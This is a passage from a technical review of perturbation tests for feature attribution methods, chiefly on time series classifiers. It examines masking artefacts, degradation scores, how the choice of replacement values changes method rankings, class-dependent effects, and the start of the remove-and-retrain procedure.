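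Softening the edges of a mask can also reduce artefacts. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) builds on RISE, an image method that alters pixels more strongly the closer they are to the centre of a segment. In the fault detector, fading the signal from 2 through 1 to 0 prevents the false alarm because no jump exceeds 1. But the signal still falls to zero, and that value may itself affect a different model's output.

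A constant used as a mask has a meaning if it had one in the training data. Zero may be the resting level of a vibration sensor, the reading of a disconnected one, or the typical value for one class, such as an appliance that is switched off. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) points out that overwriting important points with a value that the classifier associates with the predicted class could strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it. A correct attribution method would then fail the perturbation test for that class and might pass it for the others. Scattering the mask can replace one false meaning with another, because a full second of zeros looks like a loose electrode, whereas an isolated zero looks more like a brief electrical glitch.

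The pattern of a mask can itself push a model towards particular classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As more patches were removed, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. It classified a masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible.

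*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) likewise finds that an unnatural colour, the shape of the mask, or both can cause the shift. The mask's shape can also reveal information it is supposed to hide. For example, premature ventricular beats usually have a wide QRS complex, so a mask that exactly covers the complex is wider for these beats, and the width of the flat patch still carries some information about the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces such leaks in images by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise, which makes the filled area harder to recognise.

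Masking some readings can also change the others if the recording is normalised afterwards. Many models subtract the mean of each recording and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose 90 of 100 readings are 0 and the other 10 form a pulse of height 10. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the pulse has a value of 3 after normalisation. If we overwrite half the pulse with zeros first, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.18, so the remaining half has a normalised value of 4.36. Any change in the model's output could then come from the missing half of the pulse or from the 45% increase in the normalised value of the remaining half.

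If a recording is normalised after masking, filling the masked readings with the recording's own mean still changes the remaining ones. Replacing a random half of a long signal with its mean halves the variance, so normalisation stretches the remaining readings by 41%. This effect depends on how many readings we replace and on their values, but hardly at all on whether they are next to each other. Masking after normalisation avoids it, unless the network contains layers that normalise each input again.

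When a signal has several channels, masking can also break the relationships between them. In an ECG, lead II is the sum of leads I and III. Setting lead I alone to zero breaks this rule throughout the mask, by an amount equal to the original voltage. Setting all three leads to zero over the same window preserves the rule, and so does linear interpolation of all three, because the interpolated lead II is still the sum of the other two. Many point-by-point tests choose the points to mask separately in each channel, which breaks the rule at nearly every masked point.

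Blücher and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced patches of photographs with pieces of others. Each piece was natural on its own, but the network's confidence in the original class fell quickly, which they attribute to the contradiction between old and new content.

### Separating information from artefacts

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of examples, to measure how far masked signals lie from real ones. But a distance between inputs doesn't measure how much of a drop in the output is an artefact. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to put a limit on that share for images.

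They draw a perturbation curve of the network's accuracy for each order of masking. Let F be the area above the most-relevant-first curve up to some share n, which is the accumulated loss of accuracy, and let U be the same area for the least-relevant-first curve. Each is the sum of an information part and an artefact part:

F = F(information) + F(artefact)

U = U(information) + U(artefact)

We can measure only F and U. Brocki and Chung assume that losing information never raises accuracy, so neither information part is negative. It follows that U(artefact) is at most U. If artefacts depended only on how much of the image we mask, the two artefact parts would be equal, and therefore

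F(artefact) = U(artefact) ≤ U

The loss from masking the least relevant pixels first, U, would then be an upper limit on the artefact from masking the most relevant pixels first, and the part of F due to lost information would lie between F − U and F.

Artefacts may also depend on which pixels we mask, so they added a correction. They gave each image a mask computed for a different, randomly chosen image and shifted it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The shift is necessary because the main object is usually near the centre, so an unshifted mask would still tend to cover it. A borrowed mask should hide relevant and irrelevant content equally often, whichever end of the ranking it comes from, but it keeps its texture. Write D for the F of a given method with borrowed masks minus the U of squared SmoothGrad, also with borrowed masks. (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of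 the image, and the squared version squares them first. Brocki and Chung chose it because it had the smallest U.) The information parts roughly cancel, which leaves

D ≈ F(artefact) − U(artefact of squared SmoothGrad)

Moving the last term to the other side, and using the fact that it cannot exceed the U of squared SmoothGrad, gives the final limit:

F(artefact) ≤ δ = U of squared SmoothGrad + D, with D set to zero if it is negative

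They applied this to ResNet-50 and the ImageNet validation photographs. The replacement was a Gaussian blur with a radius of 14 pixels, strong enough to bring accuracy close to zero when they blurred the whole image. Uniform random noise, which they also tried, made accuracy fall faster in both orders. With blurring, the areas were as follows, all multiplied by 100:

| Source of the ranking | F, up to 20% masked | δ, up to 20% | F, up to 40% masked | δ, up to 40% |
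|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

At 20%, artefacts could account for at most 3% of SmoothGrad's area, and the ranking of the five stays the same wherever the true values lie within their limits. At 40%, the ranges for the two versions of SmoothGrad overlap. Brocki and Chung conclude that artefacts exist but are small enough to allow a meaningful ranking, at least with blurring.

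That seems fair for their setting, but the limit is less strict than it looks. Losing information can raise accuracy if the masked pixels were evidence for a wrong class, and U would then understate the artefact. The correction also assumes that borrowed masks of the same size remove the same amount of information, whichever method produced them. This is doubtful because a network can often infer an isolated pixel from its neighbours but not the contents of a large patch. If scattered masks remove less information, D understates the extra artefacts they cause. The numbers also don't apply to signals filled with zeros, where the edges are much sharper than those of a blur.

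### Do artefacts cancel between the two orders?

If artefacts depend only on the amount masked, they lower both curves equally and cancel out of the degradation score. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) rely on this cancellation for signals in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. They found that unsuitable replacement values could push a class probability from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, however relevant the changed points were. They note that the two curves then nearly coincide, which gives a score near zero.

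The table above is evidence against the assumption. If it were true, D would be close to zero and δ would be about the same in every row. But δ is four times as large for random pixels as for SmoothGrad at 20%, and three times as large at 40%. Random masks are the most scattered of the five, and plain gradients, which are known for grainy maps, have the next largest limit.

In signals we can count the edges. Return to the flat signal at 2, now with 500 readings, and replace the detector with a model whose output is 1 minus 0.002 for every jump larger than 1. No reading is more important than any other, so every attribution method deserves a degradation score of zero. Overwriting 100 readings with zeros, away from the ends, gives:

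| Arrangement of the 100 zeros | Jumps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 2 | 0.996 |
| Ten separate blocks of 10 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Chosen at random | 160 on average | 0.68 |
| All isolated | 200 | 0.60 |

Artefacts cancel for a random ranking, because both orders produce about 160 jumps. They don't cancel for a method that gives its highest scores to isolated readings and its lowest scores to one long stretch. At this point in the masking, that method's most-relevant-first curve is at 0.60 and its least-relevant-first curve is at 0.996. The gap of almost 0.4 comes entirely from the arrangement of the scores, though it looks like strong evidence of faithfulness. A method that marks one solid block as important and scatters its lowest scores over the rest would get a negative gap of similar size. With linear interpolation, both gaps would be zero.

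Gradient-based methods often produce maps with sharp peaks and long quiet stretches, so this bias could easily affect published comparisons. It is also hard to detect from the curves alone, since real faithfulness produces the same gap. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients made the output of image networks fall faster at first than the other two methods tested. However, a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were removed, while still looking almost intact. The review compares this to an adversarial example, an input with a tiny alteration that fools the network, and reports no such problem for occlusion or layer-wise relevance propagation. A simple inpainting algorithm had filled the removed pixels to avoid visible artefacts, but it did not prevent the problem.

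For ECG networks, *Signal or noise?* finds a much faster decline with SmoothGrad than with GradCAM, whose maps are coarse. This could be because SmoothGrad's scattered masks do extra damage or because SmoothGrad is more faithful.

Scattered zeros remove little information because, as in the autoregressive signal, the surviving readings determine a single missing reading much more closely than they determine the middle of a long gap. Scattered zeros also create many edges, so a large share of any drop they cause is likely to be an artefact. For a constant fill, longer blocks are better because they remove more information and create fewer edges.

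Blücher and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they measured how well an image network kept its confidence in the original class as they removed patches in random order. Filling with a constant did less harm with a few large patches than with many small ones, whereas inpainting was more reliable with small patches, which are easier to fill plausibly. The choice of replacement affected their score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches and 0.037 for their shape. Šimić and colleagues also found that, for signals, the replacement matters more than the size of the altered regions.

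Taking the difference between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves ranks attribution methods more consistently than using either curve alone. Blücher and colleagues ranked the methods under 40 combinations of replacement, patch number and network. They got 17 different rankings from the most-relevant-first curve and 23 from the least-relevant-first curve, but only 7 from the difference, and those 7 differed mainly in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. A stable ranking may still be wrong, because a method with scattered scores could gain the same unfair advantage under many replacements.

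Even when artefacts cancel out in a comparison between explanation methods, they can hide differences between those methods. Once an artefact has driven the output to its minimum, losing more information can't lower it further, so a good method scores no better than a poor one. Jain and colleagues tested explanations of ResNet-50 from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of an input. They removed the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: LIME's explanation of the network itself, its explanation of a network trained from a different random start, its explanation of a different kind of network, and a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate.

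The curves can differ more when a network tolerates masking. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) included masked photographs in training, and the area between the curves for Integrated Gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7. This training changes the network as well as its artefacts, but such a large rise would be surprising if subtracting one curve from the other had already removed the artefacts.

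### Outputs that training did not determine

The complaint so far has been that we can't tell two causes of a drop apart. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this complaint is too weak. They argue that nothing is ambiguous for one fixed model, because replacing the features is what changed the prediction. The model might have responded differently if its training data had included such inputs, but it would then have been a different model.

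Hase and colleagues argue that people who look at importance scores expect to learn how the model has come to treat features as evidence, which should depend on the training data and the learning procedure. But when an input is unlike anything in training, the data have little influence on the output, which depends largely on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and settings such as the strength of regularisation. Scores computed from that output depend on these factors too. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, because the scores convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

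Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a special mask token and measures how much the output changes. The importance of each word is therefore the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in this training, so the data could not teach the model what to return for it, and every explanation subtracts the same arbitrary number.

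The heartbeat network has the same problem. In the earlier example, flattening the QRS complex lowered its output from 0.92 to 0.40. Suppose a second network, trained on the same beats from different initial weights, gives the same output as the first on every real beat but returns 0.85 for the flattened one. The complex would score 0.07 for the second network and 0.52 for the first. Each score is correct for its network, but the difference between them doesn't come from anything either network learned about heartbeats.

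Hase and colleagues tested how the method of removing words affects a text classifier's accuracy. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of removing them. The missing words were the same each time, so differences in accuracy came from the method of removal. With BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a generative model was often the worst option, more than 10 points behind the best, so a plausible replacement does not guarantee a reliable output.

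Hase and colleagues also trained models on texts with random words missing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they searched for the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. The best sets from a random search lowered it by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and by 31.6 points in the models trained with missing words. They infer that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme, so a high score may be a poor measure of the explanation's quality. They acknowledge that their training may not entirely remove the influence of random initialisation.

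These experiments show that the method of removal has a large effect, but they don't directly measure how much a given word's importance varies between random starts. The erratic networks in Hooker and colleagues' simulations are more direct evidence of this variation, though only for numerical inputs. The argument also doesn't extend to the fault detector, because a person wrote its rule and it has no random initial weights. Zeros still produce a false score in the detector because they add a fault to a signal that had none.

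## Comparing replacement values on an unchanged model

Three groups have tested how much the replacement matters by keeping a trained network's weights and the importance scores fixed and changing only the values written into the masked part. They used largely the same public datasets. In all three studies, changing the replacement could change which attribution method performed best.

### Counting changed predictions

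Schlegel and Keim tried 16 replacements on three datasets. FordA and FordB hold engine recordings of 500 readings each, and the task is to detect whether the engine shows a particular symptom. ElectricDevices holds recordings of 96 readings from seven classes of device. Schlegel and Keim trained a small convolutional network on each dataset and used seven attribution methods to score the points in its training signals. Then they replaced the top-scoring 1% of points in each signal, the top 2% and so on up to 75%, and recorded when the predicted class changed, if it did.

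Nine of the replacements worked point by point: zero, the signal's own mean, the mean, maximum or minimum of the whole dataset, the inverted value, a random value, and two values far above and far below the normal range. The other seven did similar things to segments a tenth as long as the signal. These are some of the numbers of changed predictions for the engine data:

| Dataset and replacement | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
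|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (3,601 signals), single zeros | 1,744 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| FordA, segments of very low values | 2,088 | 1,768 | 1,639 | 2,049 |
| FordB (3,636 signals), single zeros | 1,777 | 1,777 | 1,614 | 1,777 |
| FordB, segments of zeros | 3,425 | 2,903 | 1,557 | 3,472 |

On FordA, occlusion changed the most predictions of any attribution method when single points were replaced with zeros, but the fewest when segments were replaced with very low values. Saliency (the plain gradient) changed the most in that second test. On ElectricDevices, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, changed 8,906 of 8,926 predictions when the replacement was the dataset's maximum. Schlegel and Keim concluded that comparing attribution methods requires several replacement values. They recommended KernelSHAP, or saliency when time is short.

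This recommendation is hard to accept, because many of the counts barely depend on the attribution method. On FordA, each of the 54 combinations of the nine point-by-point replacements and the six methods other than occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions. It is unlikely that six rankings are equally good and nine such different values equally damaging. According to Baer and colleagues, 48.7% of FordA's training signals belong to the smaller class, which is about 1,754 signals. For FordB the share is 48.8%, or about 1,774 signals, and nearly all the corresponding counts are 1,777. The simplest explanation is that these networks assign almost any heavily altered signal to the larger class. Predictions for signals from the smaller class would then eventually change, whatever the ranking, while predictions for the other signals would not.

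Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar of their FordB network. They think it learned a range of values for one class and assigns everything else to the other, which makes it more like an outlier detector than a classifier. They also noticed that its predictions changed only after they replaced many points. So a count of changed predictions may depend more on the network's default class than on the ranking being tested.

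### Scores that use both orders

Such a count uses only the points with the highest scores. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) argued in *Perturbation Effect* that tests of this kind mislead on time series unless they also use the low-scoring points. In a much larger 2025 study, Šimić and colleagues describe the problems with using the most-relevant-first curve alone. A collapse caused by an unsuitable replacement looks like a great success unless one also draws the least-relevant-first curve. A random ranking can also produce a plausible slow decline, so the curve means little unless it is compared with one from a random ranking. A method that ranks the points in exactly the reverse order just looks poor, although reversing its scores would fix it. Averaging over the test set can also hide that a method works very well for one class and badly for the rest.

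The degradation score, which researchers first used on images, helps with all of these except the last. In the form that Baer and colleagues use, it is

degradation score = (1/m) × sum over steps i of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

where m is the number of steps, and Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the outputs after i steps in the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first orders. It is near zero if the ranking is random or if the output collapses in both orders, and negative if the ranking is backwards. For the five-point signal from the first section, the differences are 0.41, 0.60, 0.60, 0.41 and 0, so the score is 2.02 / 5 = 0.40. (The earlier figure of 0.34 also counted the untouched signal as a step.)

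Šimić and colleagues prefer to give the early steps more weight, because those steps involve the points that the method considers most and least important. Their decaying degradation score is

D = sum from i = 1 to n of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

divided by the largest value it could have,

sum from i = 2 to n of ((n − i + 1) / n)³

The second sum starts at 2 because step 1 is the untouched signal, where the two curves agree. The five-point signal has n = 6, and the weights for its five differences are 0.579, 0.296, 0.125, 0.037 and 0.005. The weighted sum is 0.505 and the largest possible value is 1.042, so the decaying score is 0.49. The score would be 1 only if one point accounted for the entire prediction and the method ranked that point first.

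To measure how consistently a method works, they use the Perturbation Effect Size:

P = share of signals with a positive D − share of signals with a negative D

If D is positive for 300 signals out of 400 and negative for the other 100, P is 0.5. The Consistency-Magnitude-Index combines P with the average D as a harmonic mean:

index = 2 / (1/|D| + 1/|P|) if D and P have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

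A harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of the two numbers. For example, if a method puts the points in a useful order in every signal but the average D is only 0.29, the index is 2 / (3.45 + 1) = 0.45. Because the formula uses absolute values, a method that consistently ranks points backwards gets the same index as one that consistently ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a user can reverse the ranking, but the user then has to check the sign separately.

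The index still depends on the replacement, and one can't tell which replacement suits a network until after the test. They therefore rank the methods once with each of several replacements and average the ranks. The weight of each replacement is the square of the highest index that any method reached with it. They illustrate this with an invented example, in which the two replacements are uniform noise and the signal's own mean:

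| Method | Index with noise (rank) | Index with the mean (rank) | Weighted average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0450 (2) | 0.4506 (1) | 1.01 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.0412 (3) | 0.4247 (2) | 2.01 |
| Feature ablation | 0.0491 (1) | 0.3099 (3) | 2.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0251 (4) | 0.1605 (4) | 4.00 |

The noise has a weight of 0.0491² = 0.0024, and the mean has a weight of 0.4506² = 0.2030, about 84 times as much. Integrated Gradients therefore has an average rank of (2 × 0.0024 + 1 × 0.2030) / 0.2054 = 1.01. With equal weights, feature ablation would have an average rank of 2 and Guided GradCAM 2.5, which would reverse their order.

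### Twenty-three replacements and five kinds of network

Šimić and colleagues applied this procedure to FordA, FordB, two datasets of fetal ECGs with many classes, and Wafer, an anomaly detection dataset in which about 90% of the signals belong to one class. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet and Inception), a recurrent network (LSTM), a vision transformer adapted to signals, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers. For each design and dataset, they trained 30 networks from different random starts and kept the best five. They cut the signals into segments of 2.5% or 10% of their length and replaced one segment at a time, in both orders, until they had replaced half the signal. With 12 attribution methods and 23 replacements, this came to 27,600 runs through the test signals of each dataset.

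For one ResNet trained on FordA, the highest index was 0.45, from feature ablation with padding, which fills a segment with the last reading before it. The best index was 0.43 with linear interpolation, 0.40 with zeros, 0.38 with a Gaussian blur, 0.23 with uniform noise and 0.20 with inverted values. Two deliberately bad replacements, plus and minus a hundred times the signal's largest absolute value, gave an index of zero for every method.

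This pattern did not hold for other data or other networks. These are the best replacements in several settings with the shorter segments, averaged over five networks:

| Dataset | Network | Best replacement | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | Linear interpolation | 0.45 |
| FordB | ResNet | Mean of the segment | 0.53 |
| Wafer | ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.46 |
| First fetal ECG set | ResNet | Copy of the preceding segment | 0.81 |
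| First fetal ECG set | Inception | Zero or the signal's mean | 0.72 |
| First fetal ECG set | LSTM | Copy of readings from both sides | 0.77 |
| First fetal ECG set | MLP | Half signal, half noise | 0.83 |
| First fetal ECG set | Vision transformer | Zero or the signal's mean | 0.77 |

ResNet and Inception are both convolutional and reached about 95% accuracy on the fetal ECGs, but different replacements worked best for each. Šimić and colleagues infer that the right replacement depends both on the data and on what the network has learned to rely on. On FordA, the best replacement differed between the two classes even for the same ResNets.

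The extreme values did surprisingly well in some settings. On Wafer they were among the most effective replacements, along with inverted values and strong noise, and they gave the MLPs a very high average index, though with a lot of variation. Šimić and colleagues suspect that the MLPs had overfitted and learned a spurious pattern, but they did not check this. Another possible reason is that the first layer of an MLP has separate weights for every time point, so a huge value moves the output further at a point with large weights than at a point with small ones. The two orders can therefore still give different curves, but the difference would reflect how the network responds to readings a hundred times too large.

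Their recommended defaults are zero, the signal's mean and the Laplace filter, which had the highest average index over all settings. The benchmark signals have a mean of zero, so the first two are the same replacement and have identical results in every table. The Laplace filter replaces each reading with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the reading itself, which is close to zero wherever the signal is smooth. That is probably why it scored about the same as zero (0.404 against 0.401 on the FordA ResNet, and 0.714 against 0.716 on the fetal ECGs with Inception). The recommendation is therefore largely to fill with the mean. It doesn't support filling with zeros when zero isn't the mean, as in the heartbeats of Kachuee and colleagues, where zero is the lowest reading.

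On average, smoothing replacements did as badly as the extreme values or worse. They leave the trends in the signal intact, so they often remove too little. Longer segments lowered the index for most replacements but hardly changed the order of the attribution methods. On FordA, the index for the best replacement fell by as much as 0.32.

Among the ten methods that work with every design, feature ablation had an average rank between 1.1 and 1.3 for four of the five designs. With the fifth, the MLP, it came third on average, and DeepLIFT did best. Integrated Gradients usually came close behind feature ablation. GradCAM, which uses a network's internal activations and their gradients, could be tested only on the two convolutional designs, where it ranked almost as high as feature ablation.

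KernelSHAP did badly throughout. On FordA with padding, its index was 0.005, lower than the 0.009 of random scores, although Schlegel and Keim had recommended it after an experiment on the same dataset. Noisy scores may explain both the low index and the recommendation. In an example from accelerometer data, Šimić and colleagues found that saliency scores were noisier than those of the two best methods, and KernelSHAP scores were much noisier still. A noisy ranking scatters the replaced points, which can do damage wherever they fall. This helps a method when the test counts changed predictions, but not when the test subtracts one order from the other and both are equally scattered. On FordB with segments of zeros, KernelSHAP and saliency changed the most predictions, and occlusion, which tends to give smoother scores, changed the fewest.

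### Good scores from only one class

Baer and colleagues asked whether these tests work equally well for all classes. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each of four datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices) and applied five attribution methods to 300 test signals from each class. They replaced 2% of the points at a time, up to half the signal. Besides six common replacements, they tried constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The signals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a signal could plausibly reach even the ends of this range.

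They then subtracted a penalty for differences between the classes:

class-adjusted score = average degradation score − α × Δ

For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their average scores. For more classes, it is half the average difference over all pairs. The factor α can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and they set it to 1. With two classes of equal size, the formula then has a simple meaning. The average of two numbers minus half the difference between them is the smaller number, so the adjusted score is the degradation score of the class for which the method works worse. We can also recover the score of the other class, as twice the average minus the adjusted score. For occlusion and the InceptionTime network on FordA, this gives:

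| Replacement | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| Local mean | 0.198 | 0.000 | 0.396 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| Opposite sign | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Uniform noise | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.038 |
| Inverted value | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.036 |

Nearly all of the score comes from one class, whatever the replacement. Baer and colleagues conclude that the most effective replacements often show the largest differences between classes. On FordA this follows partly from arithmetic. If one class always scores zero, the difference between the classes equals the other class's score, so it grows with the average. Baer and colleagues suspect that one class does not respond because of the learned links between constants and classes mentioned in the last section, an idea they later pursued with artificial signals.

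The counts from Schlegel and Keim fit this explanation, although they come from different networks. If a network assigns almost any altered signal to class A, its output for class A stays high in both orders, and the degradation score for signals in that class is near zero even if the ranking is perfect. The test is then useful for comparing attribution methods only on the other class. Šimić and colleagues also found a higher index for FordA signals with the symptom than for those without it. They attribute this to the network needing fewer points to detect a symptom, but a tendency to classify altered signals as "no symptom" would have a similar effect.

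Class differences mattered less on ElectricDevices. With the local mean, occlusion's score on ResNet fell only from 0.272 to 0.219 after the adjustment. However, Baer and colleagues point out that averaging over the 21 pairs of the dataset's seven classes can hide one class that behaves very differently.

With the network and occlusion scores unchanged, changing the replacement constant could reverse the sign of the class-adjusted score. For occlusion and InceptionTime on FordB, the score was −0.076 with a constant of −1, 0.015 with zero, 0.039 with 0.5 and 0.005 with 2. On Wafer it was −0.423 with −1.5 and 0.056 with 1. Testing Wafer only with −1.5 would suggest that occlusion gets the order badly wrong for one of the classes, while testing only with 1 would suggest a weak but correct order for both. Neither constant is an unusual reading for such a signal, so avoiding extreme values would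 not prevent this disagreement.

Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each class and testing individual signals with several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes. Reporting by class takes almost no extra work, since the test already produces the scores.

### Choosing replacements by their own results

The weighting scheme of Šimić and colleagues is partly circular. They assume that a replacement is suitable if the best attribution method separates the two curves widely, but the test is meant to check whether a wide separation means that the method is faithful. If a replacement creates artefacts that favour one method, the gap between the curves grows, the replacement gets more weight, and the favoured method moves up the ranking.

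The flat signal from the last section shows how this could happen. Filling it with zeros produced a false gap of almost 0.4, while linear interpolation correctly produced none. The highest index for interpolation is therefore zero, as is its weight, so the final ranking would depend entirely on the incorrect result from zero filling.

Šimić and colleagues reduce this risk by replacing whole segments. If each segment covers 2.5% of the flat signal, overwriting a fifth of the signal replaces eight segments. This creates anywhere from two jumps if the segments are all adjacent to 16 if they are all separate, so the gap is at most 0.03. Baer and colleagues replaced individually ranked points, which can be much more scattered. Replacing whole segments still doesn't prevent other kinds of artefact, such as a constant that resembles one of the classes.

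The results for extreme values are more direct evidence against the weighting. On FordA, these values correctly got a weight of zero. But with the MLPs and on Wafer, the same scheme would give them a high weight, even though the study included them as examples of what not to do. So the index can be used to reject a replacement that destroys the output in both orders, but a high index does not show that the altered signals resemble real ones.

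Šimić and colleagues defend the index by reporting that it never exceeded 0.006 on an untrained network and that random scores almost always came last on trained ones. These checks exclude some simple failures, but an untrained network hasn't learned to associate a flat segment or a particular value with any class, so it can't show artefacts that come from training. Random scores can't show artefacts of arrangement, because these cancel for a random ranking.

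One alternative is to give every replacement the same weight. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, use four: the average of the dataset at the same time step, the average over all time steps, and Gaussian noise around each of these. They measure the loss of accuracy with a committee of up to five classifiers, so they test how informative an explanation is for classifiers in general, not how faithful it is to one network. On an artificial dataset that was hard to classify, the known correct explanation ranked sixth with a single replacement, such as the average at each time step, and first with all four.

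Equal weights avoid the circularity but let an unsuitable replacement count as much as a good one. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the results for each classifier and replacement so that the best and worst methods are always at opposite ends of the same range. Rescaling the indices in the invented example above this way would make the 0.024 difference between the best and worst methods under noise count as much as the 0.29 difference under the mean.

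Another reply is that subtracting one curve from the other makes the rankings much more consistent, as it did in the image tests by Blücher and colleagues, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found otherwise. It compared 12 attribution methods with ten replacements on an image network, using 14,000 explanations, and rankings based on the difference were as unstable as those based on either curve alone. The paper attributes the disagreement to the replacements that Blücher and colleagues used, none of which removed very much information. Baer and colleagues also used the difference between the curves, and their results suggest that rankings can be just as unstable for signals. For the Wafer ResNet, occlusion scored highest of the five methods when the replacement was the local mean (0.329) and lowest when it was Gaussian noise (−0.164).

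Without known answers, the test cannot show which of two conflicting rankings is right. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how someone could exploit this. On images of handwritten digits, layer-wise relevance propagation was the worst of three methods when they replaced pixels with uniform noise and the best when they blurred the pixels. Both replacements are common in published work, so an author could choose the one that favours a new method without appearing to do anything improper. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking methods over many settings, which makes such manipulation harder, but researchers must still choose which settings to include.

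Some recent studies still rely on one replacement. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) warn that naive alterations can break the continuity and seasonality of a time series, but they test their explanations of forecasts by replacing the top-ranked time steps with each channel's mean over the dataset. They do compare the effect with that of replacing random and low-ranked steps.

### Methods that resemble the test

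Feature ablation ranked first in most of the comparisons by Šimić and colleagues. Like their test, it replaces parts of the signal. They ran it with the default settings of Captum, a software library, which set one point at a time to zero. Zero is also one of the replacements in the test, so feature ablation may rank high partly because it and the test share artefacts.

Besides feature ablation, several of the highest-ranked methods measure roughly what a test with zeros measures. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the signal with a reference signal, which is all zeros by default in Captum. Multiplying each reading by its gradient, another method that did well on the engine data, estimates how much the output would change if that reading went to zero.

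Feature ablation kept its lead on FordA when the test used padding, which suggests that this overlap is not the only reason for the lead. Its index was 0.45, and the next best method, DeepLIFT, had 0.34. Padding replaces a segment with the last reading before it, which is usually not zero. Baer and colleagues also found that occlusion scored highest on FordB with InceptionTime when they used Gaussian noise (0.182, with Integrated Gradients second at 0.130).

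On Wafer, occlusion did lose its lead. With InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, occlusion scored 0.278 and no other method scored more than 0.079. With Gaussian noise, occlusion fell to −0.204, the lowest of the five methods, and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over noisy inputs and random reference signals, came first with 0.177. A shared artefact would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because the network associates one of the replacements with a class.

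Tests with zeros also did not always favour feature ablation. On the accelerometer recordings, which come from people walking, running, sawing or imitating a seizure, zeros were one of the two most effective replacements, but the gradient multiplied by the reading came first and DeepLIFT second. GradCAM provides better evidence, because it uses neither a replacement value nor a reference signal and yet did nearly as well as feature ablation on convolutional networks. It came first with the longer segments. Šimić and colleagues attribute this to its blurry scores, which suit a test that replaces large regions. GradCAM therefore also resembles the test, but in scale rather than in replacement value.

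A cleaner experiment would compute feature ablation scores with several replacements and test each set of scores with each replacement. If scores did well only when tested with the replacement used to compute them, a shared artefact would be the likely cause. None of these studies makes this comparison, so the size of feature ablation's unfair advantage is still unknown.

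## Removing features and retraining the model

A network can respond arbitrarily to replacement values that were absent from its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Sara Hooker (not the Hooker who studied permutation) and three colleagues at Google, addresses this by training a new network on data that already contain the replacements. This test, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), is still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says it takes a lot of computation but is one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it, among other tests, to support a new attribution method.

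### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original data and use the attribution method to score every point of every training and test example.
2. In each example, overwrite the highest-scoring 10% of points with a fixed value. The Google study used the average of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design from random initial weights on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
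4. Repeat the training (five times in the Google study) to average out differences between runs.
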